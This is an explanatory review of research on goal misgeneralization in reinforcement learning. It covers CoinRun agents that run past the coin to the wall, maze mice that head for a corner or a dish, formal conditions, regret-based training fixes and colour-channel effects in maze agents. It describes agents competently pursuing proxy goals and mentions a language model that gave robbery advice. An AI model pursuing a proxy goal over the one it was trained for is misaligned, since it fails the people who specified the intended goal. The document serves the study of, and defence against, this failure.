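# Candidate causes of goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning

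## What goal misgeneralization is and what an explanation must show

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for in training. Researchers first demonstrated it in 2021 and called it an objective robustness failure, a name that "goal misgeneralization" has since replaced. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. An agent trained on this game becomes good at it, but when the coin is somewhere in the middle of the level, the agent runs past it and continues to the right end, still avoiding the enemies and obstacles.

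In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, in response. Training adjusts the agent so that its later actions bring in more reward. The rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes is its policy, here a neural network that takes in the game's pixels. CoinRun is one of the Procgen games, which generate each level afresh so that a policy cannot succeed by memorising a few layouts. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that makes an action more probable when it turns out better than expected and limits how far the policy can move in any one update. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was at a random but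 reachable spot. Such a difference between the situations an agent trained in and those it later meets is called a distribution shift. The agent mostly ignored the coin in the test levels, though it sometimes ran into it by accident.

A control experiment by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, makes it hard to believe that the agent was trying for the coin and missing. They repeated the original experiment with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, averaged the results over ten training runs with different random seeds, and then made the coin invisible. Agents that had trained with the coin always at the end earned almost the same reward on the test levels whether or not they could see it. So they earned that reward by bumping into the coin on the way to the wall.

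### Incompetence and bad rewards

Most failures under distribution shift are capability failures, in which the agent stops doing anything useful. Shah and colleagues show both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it competently and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own past reward. It earned a large negative score, whereas standing still or acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

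That difference in damage is one reason to distinguish the two failures. Another, from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), is that work that usually helps generalization could be useless or harmful when the problem is goal misgeneralization. Suppose an agent plans with a learned model of how the world changes and a learned model of what is rewarding. Improving the world model should make the agent less clumsy in new situations, but if the reward model is skewed, it also makes the agent better at getting the wrong thing.

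The other neighbouring failure is a badly specified reward, where the designers wrote down the wrong objective and the agent maximised it. Koch and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization by the agent's score on the reward it trained on. An agent that exploits a bad reward does something unintended but scores well, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly. CoinRun's reward is correctly specified, since the agent receives it if and only if it collects the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the game to make this point and adds that both faults can occur together, when a designer specifies the goal imperfectly and the agent then generalizes badly from that imperfect goal.

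We can distinguish goal misgeneralization from a faulty reward only if we know which behavior the reward favored. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which still gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. The model may have learned to "be informative" from innocuous questions and then done the same with harmful ones, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, which seems right.

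### Agents and devices

Saying that the CoinRun agent "pursues" the end of the level attributes a goal to it, but nobody has looked inside the network and found one. Koch and colleagues instead attribute a behavioural objective to the agent, meaning the goal that best describes what it does, whether or not the network represents that goal. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict its behaviour. Their 2021 version defines the term only informally. The later version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), gives a formula, using a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

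The test compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device is a fixed rule from observations to actions, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent, in this technical sense, is a reward function together with the actions that would maximise it. Both descriptions allow for slips: with some probability ε the system does something other than what the rule or the goal dictates. Given a trajectory τ, the record of what the system observed and did, one asks how probable it would be under all the goals on a list, weighted by their prior plausibility η and averaged over every slip rate:

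$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}\eta(R)\int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau\mid R)\,d\varepsilon$$

$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is defined like $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, but with devices in place of goals. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and its trajectory is more likely under the mixture of agents than under the mixture of devices. If the two mixtures are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the trajectory came from an agent is $p_{\text{agt}}/(p_{\text{agt}}+p_{\text{dev}})$.

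Langosco and colleagues checked this on a 20-by-20 grid. To imitate goal misgeneralization, they generated paths that always took the shortest route to one fixed square, while the intended goal had moved to a random square elsewhere. To imitate a capability failure, they took a policy that covered only one route from one starting point, placed it at a random square, and let it wander for 50 steps unless it reached that route. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that the misgeneralizing policy was an agent, and 0.0674 for the capability failure. The second result is consistent with what Orseau and colleagues had found for purely random movement. Neither the agent nor the device description fits such movement well, but over 100 random steps the device description had a probability of 0.92 and the agent description 0.08.

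The researchers wrote these trajectories by rule to match the behaviour they had seen in trained agents. The check therefore shows that the formula sorts clear cases correctly, but the numbers are not measurements of the CoinRun network.

A deeper limit, which Orseau and colleagues acknowledge, is that the verdict on whether a system is an agent or a device depends on the observer's priors. In the grid check, the list of possible goals includes every accessible square, while a device can detect only the type of cell in front of it. Such a device cannot head for a fixed square from every starting point, so the agent description easily fits better. If devices could read their own coordinates, the difference in fit would be smaller. Some of Orseau and colleagues' own examples look purposeful but turn out to be devices. A system that follows walls may seem to have the goal of avoiding them, but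 a simple turning rule explains its path far better. The CoinRun agent could likewise be heading for the end of the level or obeying a rule like "move right and jump over things", and Koch and colleagues describe it both ways.

The 2021 paper called a more rigorous account of the behavioural objective "obviously desirable" and allowed that better-grounded categories may one day replace the division between failures of objective and failures of capability. It also cautioned that its experiments show that such failures exist but do not prove that they will occur in problems people care about. The 2022 formula provides the more rigorous account, but the other two caveats still apply.

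Shah and colleagues offer a rival definition that covers any learning system and adds the requirement that the model be capable of the intended goal at test. They count a model as capable if a little further tuning would get it to perform the task well. Suppose a CoinRun agent had never learned to steer to a coin on a ledge in mid-level, and would need long retraining to do so. Its run to the wall would still be goal misgeneralization under the agents-and-devices definition, but Shah and colleagues would classify it as a capability failure. Their stricter definition is closer to the worry that started this research, but they call their notion of capability provisional, and applying the definition requires an extra experiment that few people run.

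### Two conditions, and why they are not enough

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that still work after the distribution shift. An agent that has memorised button presses for a handful of levels will fail when the levels change. Second, there must be a proxy, a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training but leads to different behaviour after the shift.

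*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) states the second condition more precisely. A level is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there reduces reward by at least some margin C. The shift is proxy-distinguishing when distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. The worrying case is when α is very close to zero and β is very close to one. In the basic CoinRun experiment, α is exactly zero because the coin is always at the end of the level during training.

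Neither condition predicts which goal the agent will learn. An agent that had learned to go for the coin would have trained on the same diverse levels, with the same proxy available, and earned the same score. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the conditions are weak, because almost every real problem requires diverse training and complex environments contain many proxies. Shah and colleagues likewise write that their own framework "does not predict in advance whether training will yield the intended or misgeneralized goal".

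This problem is generally called underspecification. Several solutions fit the training data equally well but differ outside training. Shah and colleagues give a small example without a neural network. Software that books flights for Alice learns from her past choices by searching for three weights, on cost, number of stops and night travel. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. Two past bookings give four inequalities that the weights must satisfy. The true weights satisfy them, but so do 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who likes paying more and flying at night. The software happens to settle on the second set, which gets both training examples right but leads it to book Alice the worst flight on the next list.

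D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same thing in working systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong feature, so a predictor that relied only on the right features could not reach the best training score. In an underspecified problem, a good solution can reach the best training score, but training may return a different solution that scores equally well. They identify underspecification when models that differ only in their random seed score alike on held-out data but diverge on tests outside it. Basic CoinRun is underspecified in this sense because an agent that went for the coin would have scored just as well in training.

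The older literature on inverse reinforcement learning studies the reverse problem, in which an observer watches an agent behave optimally and tries to infer its reward function. Ng and Russell, who introduced the subject, noted that infinitely many reward functions may fit any behaviour in a fixed environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two kinds. The first is representational, because multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them leaves the best behaviour unchanged. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) over four states lead to the same best behaviour, so the observer cannot distinguish them and does not need to. The second is experimental, and arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in this environment but would lead to different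 behaviour in another. Experimental ambiguity shrinks with every new environment the observer can try, because the true reward must fit the agent's behaviour in all of them. If the observer can choose the environments freely, the number needed grows only logarithmically.

As Koch and colleagues point out, the CoinRun agent is in the observer's position, because many reward functions fit its history of actions and rewards. Moving the coin would help distinguish between these functions, but training never included that experiment.

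The parallel is good but incomplete, because an ideal observer uses all the information in the data, while training may not. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives an example in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. Since the reward arrives only after the delay, an ideal observer could infer that it depends on the lamp rather than the button. But training selects on behaviour, and an agent that maximises button presses presses the button as often as one that maximises lamplight, so a proxy goal can survive training even when the data rule it out.

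### What tips the balance

Underspecification explains why an agent could learn the wrong goal in CoinRun, but not why training consistently favours the right-hand end over the coin. If the choice were roughly random, we would expect some runs to learn to pursue the coin and others the wall. But average reward across Shah and colleagues' ten runs barely changed when the coin became invisible, and it would have dropped noticeably if a fair share of them had learned to go for the coin. The cause of this consistent preference is usually called inductive bias, which means whatever in the network or the training algorithm favours one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

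Koch and colleagues tried to say what the bias favours. Following *Risks from Learned Optimization*, they listed four factors and said that the list was not exhaustive:

- The proxy is simpler than the true reward. "Move as far right as possible" needs no recognition of coins.
- The true reward is sparse and the proxy dense, so that the agent meets the proxy far more often.
- The true reward is hard to predict without the proxy, while the proxy itself is easy to predict.
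- The network is small. If the true reward is hard to predict, a network with more capacity may model it better and so have less need of a substitute.

One analogy is human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced creatures that care about food, friendship and love. *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that such proxies might be favored because they require less computation. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain makes that calculation unnecessary. However, the paper also says that there is "currently no complete theory" of the factors involved, and evolution is at best a loose model of PPO.

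The 2022 paper gives a shorter list that mainly emphasizes simplicity and density. Some trimming was reasonable because the 2021 entries overlap. A simple proxy will often be easy to predict, and the remark about capacity only applies when the true reward is hard. Some entries are also much easier to test than others. Anyone can count a network's parameters, or how often an agent meets a key or a coin, but simplicity is harder to measure. "Go right" is short in English and takes few distinct actions, but neither fact establishes whether it is simple for a convolutional network reading pixels. The 2021 paper left all four factors to later empirical work, and the experiments since then on simplicity and density address only part of the list.

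This brings up what seems to me the central difficulty of the whole subject.

"Inductive bias" names whatever the data leave undecided, so citing it after the fact explains nothing. Koch and colleagues trained a maze agent to fetch a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It went for the star almost every time, and they concluded that an agent's inductive biases determine how its objective generalizes in such cases. That is true, but it would have been just as true if the agent had gone for the red gem. An explanation requires measuring the bias independently of the outcome. One could train the same network on tasks where only colour predicts the reward and on others where only shape does, see which it learns faster, and then test whether the agent follows that feature when both are available.

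### What would count as evidence for a cause

The most direct evidence comes from changing the suspected cause, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the agent learns a different goal. Holding everything else fixed is hard. Placing the coin at random in some of the training levels weakens the link between coin and wall, but it also gives the agent practice at new routes. Enlarging the coin so that the network detects it sooner also makes the agent hit it more often by accident. A convincing experiment therefore needs a control that produces the same side effect without changing the suspected cause. It also needs several seeds, because D'Amour and colleagues showed that the seed alone can change what a model does outside its training data.

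The other way to test a candidate cause is by prediction. Researchers first measure the factor, then predict which goal the agent will turn out to have, and only then move the coin. This is most useful when two candidate causes imply different goals, for instance when the simpler of two proxies is also the one the agent encounters less often.

Identifying an agent's goal does not explain why the agent has it. The invisible-coin test is what D'Amour and colleagues would call a contrastive evaluation, which changes one thing in the input and observes how the output changes. The test shows that the policy hardly responds to the coin, but not why training produced such a policy. Much of the evidence on goal misgeneralization is descriptive in this way.

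Even a well-established cause might rarely matter. Shah and colleagues warn that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. They would like someone to vary, at test time, the features that stay fixed during training and measure what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, the coin's position is the natural feature to start with, because an experimenter can directly set how often it moves in training.

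## How often training separates the reward from a proxy

In basic CoinRun, the coin is next to the right-hand wall in every training level, so an agent that runs to the wall always collects the reward. A correlation like this between a feature and the reward is spurious if it holds in training but fails later. Image classifiers also learn spurious correlations. Shah and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. They also describe a classifier whose training pictures of wolves all had snow in them. It labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow and a husky if there was not.

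The correlation between the coin and the wall does not have to be perfect. The coin could be at the wall in 98 levels out of 100, or always near the wall without touching it. If the correlation causes the agent to learn the wrong goal, then weakening it should change the goal. If the agent switches to the coin after training on a few levels where the coin has moved, little else was favouring the wall. If it still runs to the wall after thousands of such levels, something other than the correlation must be favouring the wall.

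### Moving the coin in a few levels

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin at a random spot in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels and at the end of the level in the rest. They then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always at a random spot, and counted how often it reached the end without getting the coin. They separately counted how often agents died or got stuck on levels like those in training, so that they would not mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

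Moving the coin in only 2% of training levels, about 2,000 of the usual 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, even though running to the wall still earned the full reward in the other 98%. Moving the coin more often reduced misgeneralization further.

The sweep is nearly a direct test of the cause, since the network, the algorithm and the reward stayed the same. Moving the coin also gives the agent extra practice, but this probably explains little of the improvement, because the original agent could already get past enemies and obstacles on its way to the wall.

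Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would run into it by accident. Their 0% agent, which had never trained with a moved coin, missed the coin slightly less often than such a policy would, so it seems to have been slightly attracted to it. Shah and colleagues' agents, however, scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. The two groups used different training algorithms, and only Shah and colleagues' network had a memory. Either difference might explain the disagreement. Any attraction was weak, since both groups' agents usually ran past the coin.

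Shah and colleagues also weakened the correlation by widening the stretch of the level in which the coin could appear. They spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the coin was short of the end in about two thirds of these training levels. The agent learned to go for coins anywhere in the level, including the left-hand four fifths, where it had never trained with a coin. Training apparently has to separate the coin from the wall, but it does not have to include every place where the coin might later appear.

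### Moving the cheese near the corner

A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues gave a less encouraging result. They trained an agent, a mouse, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

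A small stretch of the level sufficed in CoinRun, but a small region did not suffice in the maze. This may be partly because pursuing the proxy loses the agent more reward in CoinRun. These agents discount future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a reward that arrives 20 steps later is worth about 2% less. A mouse that goes to the corner and then looks for nearby cheese therefore loses very little. A CoinRun agent that has jumped past the coin and reached the wall gets nothing unless it turns back. Langosco and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the distance between the proxy and the reward matters as well as how often they separate.

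Fixed corners can cause problems for decision trees as well as for neural networks that read pixels. A decision tree chooses each action by a readable series of yes-or-no tests. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the training goal is always in the top right corner of a grid and a patch of lava never moves. The test levels randomise both positions. The case study ends with a tree policy that solves the test levels and is still readable.

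### When the proxy costs almost nothing

How rare can the separating levels be before training overlooks them? Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues give a mathematical answer in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the source of the terms "distinguishing level", α, β and C. Their exact definitions compare the policies that are best for each goal. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the return that policy π can expect in level θ under the true reward R, and $\tilde R$ for the proxy reward. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true reward:

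$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that maximizes the proxy reward has a true return more than C below the highest possible true return.

Suppose the proxy is "reach the top-left corner". If the cheese is in that corner, the level is non-distinguishing because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. If walls cut the cheese off completely, the level is also non-distinguishing because every policy gets zero true reward. If the mouse can reach the cheese somewhere else, the level is usually distinguishing. The words "at least one" matter because the proxy rewards only the first visit to the corner. After that, the mouse gets the same proxy reward whether it fetches the cheese or sits still, but it loses the true reward if it sits still.

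Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the average return over the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that this produces a policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best, but they don't assume which such policy it produces. By their Theorem 1, if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

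The proof constructs such a policy. The policy pursues the proxy in every level, and in each distinguishing level it does so in a way that loses more than C. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

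For example, suppose 2% of training levels are distinguishing, so α = 0.02. A policy that pursues only the proxy has an average training return at most 0.02 below the best, so an optimizer with a tolerance of 0.02 may accept it. If 95% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.8, the policy's average deployment return is more than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 below the best. If the best possible average were 0.9 in both settings, this policy would score at least 0.88 in training and less than 0.14 in deployment.

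A policy that loses more than 0.8 in every distinguishing level loses more than 0.8α on average in training, so an optimizer with a tolerance of 0.02 must reject it once α reaches 0.025. A policy that pursues the proxy in only some of those levels could still have an average loss within the tolerance.

Theorem 1 establishes that a misgeneralizing policy is among the acceptable ones, but the policy that goes for the cheese is also acceptable, and the theorem does not give the probability that training produces either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias. The theorem's ε stands for how far a training run ends from the best policy, which an experimenter cannot look up in the run's settings. Without an independent estimate of ε, the theorem cannot be used to predict the share at which a particular agent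 will start to misgeneralize.

### The measured thresholds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore measured that share in three small games. In each game, a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 maze where every square has a one-in-four chance of being a wall. They trained the agents with PPO on fresh levels from a fixed mixture, a standard method called domain randomization. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training stops producing agents with the wrong goal.

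| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |

Below these shares, the agents were still competent. They earned high returns on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than the level had chests.

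At the settings the researchers used, a run of 200 million steps includes roughly 1.6 million levels. When 1% of levels had the cheese outside the corner, the mouse in Cheese in the Corner trained on about 16,000 such levels and still learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents needed only about 2,000 levels with a moved coin, although they replayed the same levels many times.

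More training should bring the policy closer to the best one and so reduce ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested longer training in Cheese on a Dish, with three random seeds. When 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal as it continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, extra training helped less and less, and the wrong goal persisted even after 1.5 billion steps.

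The strength of the correlation does not seem to be the whole cause, because the same share of distinguishing levels should then have roughly the same effect in every game. The mouse needed ten times as many of these levels in Cheese in the Corner as in Cheese on a Dish, even though the two games used the same network, training settings and number of steps. Keys and Chests had twice as many steps and still needed about 10%. A different ε for each game would fit these results, but it would not explain why the games differ.

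An experiment within Cheese on a Dish strengthens the case against the simple account. The agent observes the maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids, with one grid for the walls, one for the mouse and one for the cheese. In the main experiments, the researchers showed the dish's position in six identical grids to bias the network slightly towards the dish. They then varied only the number of copies. With a single copy, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Extra copies made training much more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish. The correlation was the same throughout, so the outcome must also depend on salience, meaning how readily the network learns to use each feature.

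The extra copies do not explain why Cheese in the Corner is the harder game. If anything, they make this more puzzling, because the dish had six grids of its own and the corner had none. Perhaps the corner is an easy proxy to learn because it never moves, so the mouse can go up and left without finding any object. Chance also has an effect. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* compares more than 1,000 maze agents, and the random seed alone was sometimes enough to change which wrong goal an agent learned.

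A general theory would predict these thresholds from the details of training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this kind of prediction as the central problem. It compares more than 100 training pipelines and tests the agents from each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. The CoinRun sweep was much narrower, varying only the share of levels with a moved coin.

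### Choosing levels by regret

If agents learn the wrong goal because distinguishing levels are rare, then training on those levels more often should help. The difficulty is that designers may not know what the proxy is, so they do not know which levels to look for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find these levels indirectly by measuring regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and what the current policy earns there:

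$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot of regret when the cheese is elsewhere. Suppose a second program, called the adversary, chooses the training levels so as to maximise the mouse's regret. It will choose levels with the cheese away from the corner, even though nobody has told it about corners. As the mouse learns to go for the cheese, its regret in those levels falls and the adversary moves on to others. In the idealised version the agent looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where Λ is any mixture of levels the adversary might choose:

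$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Theorem 2 guarantees that any policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret is also within ε of the best true return in deployment. Because the policy can observe the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the deployment mixture. With the earlier tolerance of 0.02, the shortfall in deployment would be at most 0.02, whereas a policy that is acceptable under ordinary training could fall short by more than 0.76.

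The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The adversary must be able to produce the levels that distinguish the reward from the proxy, and the reward must be correct in those levels, even though they are the rare cases where a designer is most likely to have made a mistake. If the agent cannot observe the whole level, a perfect policy may not exist, and the guarantee weakens. If the adversary finds only approximately the worst levels, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the adversary's error.

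Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing the levels where the agent scores worst, but the agents did not learn to solve even ordinary levels. An adversary that selects only for low scores can choose mazes in which walls cut off the cheese, since no policy can score anything there. In Cheese in the Corner, such mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has zero regret.

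The researchers tested two existing methods that approximate the regret objective. Robust prioritized level replay maintains a collection of 4,096 levels. It regularly samples new levels from the training mixture, estimates the agent's regret on them and keeps those with the highest regret for training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels it trains on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variants of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

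Both methods generally trained on distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the underlying mixture, and both worked at shares where ordinary training failed. In Cheese in the Corner, every version worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The best version, ACCEL with exact regret values, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When the share was zero, these methods had no distinguishing levels to find. A variant of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese freely still succeeded, but only because its edits created such levels.

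These results are good evidence that the share of distinguishing levels affects which goal an agent learns. Differences in general skill are unlikely to explain them, because every method used the same number of steps for policy updates and produced agents that did well on ordinary levels. Unlike other agents, those trained with regret-based methods showed little effect from extra copies of the dish, presumably because they got enough distinguishing levels to overcome the bias towards it. A feature's salience therefore matters most when levels that penalise its use are rare.

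The fixes were sometimes incomplete. When the researchers tested the trained policies on 122 versions of one maze, each with the cheese in a different square, some policies failed to get the cheese in certain squares. In another experiment, the only distinguishing levels in the training mixture had the cheese in a region around the corner. Regret-based training still sometimes produced policies that could find the cheese anywhere, while ordinary training did poorly whatever the size of the region.

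In practice, regret is hard to estimate. The researchers could calculate the best possible return exactly for these small games, but nobody can do so in most environments. A practical substitute is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average there. This works badly if the agent has never played the level well. The distinguishing levels of Keys and Chests have few chests, so the agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck. If it has always wasted time collecting unnecessary keys, its best score reflects the same mistake, and the estimated regret is close to zero. The adversary then ignores the levels that the agent most needs to train on. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests, perhaps because it filled its collection with edited copies of levels whose regret it had misestimated.

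### Following a bad partner

The maze researchers designed their correlations, but nobody planned for the agent that follows an expert through coloured spheres to learn the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues took this agent from an earlier DeepMind project on imitation learning. In training, the expert sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent learned to follow it while it was there and to remember the order of the spheres after it had gone. In the tests, the partner, whether expert or anti-expert, stayed for the whole episode.

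The agent that went on following the anti-expert could observe its own penalties, so in principle it had the information it needed to change course. But a bad partner had never appeared in training, so α was zero. Once the agent had learned to follow well, following almost never led to a penalty, so it had little opportunity to learn that a penalty was a reason to stop. An agent can therefore fail to learn to use information it can observe if using that information never improves its reward in training.

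Besides the correlation, an auxiliary loss also encouraged the agent to follow its partner. This extra error signal trained the network to predict where the partner was. Google DeepMind (2022), which describes how the agent was built, lists an attentional bias towards the expert among the minimal ingredients for this kind of imitation, along with memory, an expert that drops out and varied training worlds. Agents without all of these did worse on new tasks. The designers thus made the partner unusually prominent, much as the extra grids did for the dish.

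The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to follow selectively. This would be equivalent to moving the coin in some levels. Separating the effect of the correlation from that of the extra attention would require two experiments, one that adds bad partners while keeping the auxiliary loss and one that removes the loss while keeping only good partners.

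## Which visual features a network learns first

The extra grids in Cheese on a Dish changed which goal an agent learned. The effect of salience is easiest to study when two features predict the reward equally well in every training level, because differences in reward then can't explain why the agent learns one feature over the other.

Langosco and colleagues created such a case with a maze in which the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The line was placed randomly, so an agent could recognise it by colour or shape but could not rely on its location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding occasions when it had to pass through the red line to get there.

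In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) concluded that agents' preference for colour over shape depended largely on which of the image's colour channels the network used to find the line. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. The channel is a more arbitrary factor than the obvious explanation they were checking, which is that colour is easier to learn because every pixel carries its colour, whereas a network has to work out a shape from many pixels.

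### One line, two colour channels

Part of the original 89% may be due to agents failing to see the red line, rather than preferring colour to shape. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the network, so each square in a maze 25 squares wide is only two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the shrinking had erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

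They therefore built a simpler maze, always five squares by five, in which lines and gems came in the same eight pure colours. It had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time, compared with 40 hours for the original. This let them train 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, and test each one on the same 1,000 unseen levels.

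The researchers recorded which object each agent reached first and how many steps it took. They needed the step count because a preference means little in an agent that has lost its skill. A trained agent took 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random one. Agents heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference.

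Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. A few were competent but had no preference. The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now preferred the green line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had simply learned to seek yellow, the new line color should have made little difference.

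The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so the yellow line appears in both the red and green grids, and a network can detect it using either. A network that uses the red grid will miss a green line but still detect a yellow gem, so the agent takes the gem. A network that uses the green grid detects both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents with such networks are the ones that take the green line.

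Shape must still play some part in this account. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green grid, so an agent that used only this grid would have no reason other than shape to prefer the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that a red line attracted so few agents because the background textures favour some colours over others, so they trained 100 new agents on a plain black background. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. One would expect this if some networks had learned to use the red grid, some the green grid and some both.

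A stricter check compares the choices of individual agents. An agent that relies on the green grid should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. The two preferences were correlated across agents (R² = 0.56), but less closely than the researchers had expected.

The researchers trained another 100 agents on a red line against black, which appears in only one grid, and expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. They should have chosen the line, because both objects are visible in the red grid and the line has the right shape. The researchers could not explain this. One guess, which the study did not test, is that some networks may also have learned to check the green grid to tell the red line from the walls or the mouse, so the green in the yellow line counted against it.

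Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rarer behaviour by training 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and testing them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Anyone who searches that many results will find some oddities by chance, and the researchers dismiss one of theirs as a probable statistical artefact, but a strong preference across 1,000 test levels is not measurement noise.

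### Where shape outweighs colour

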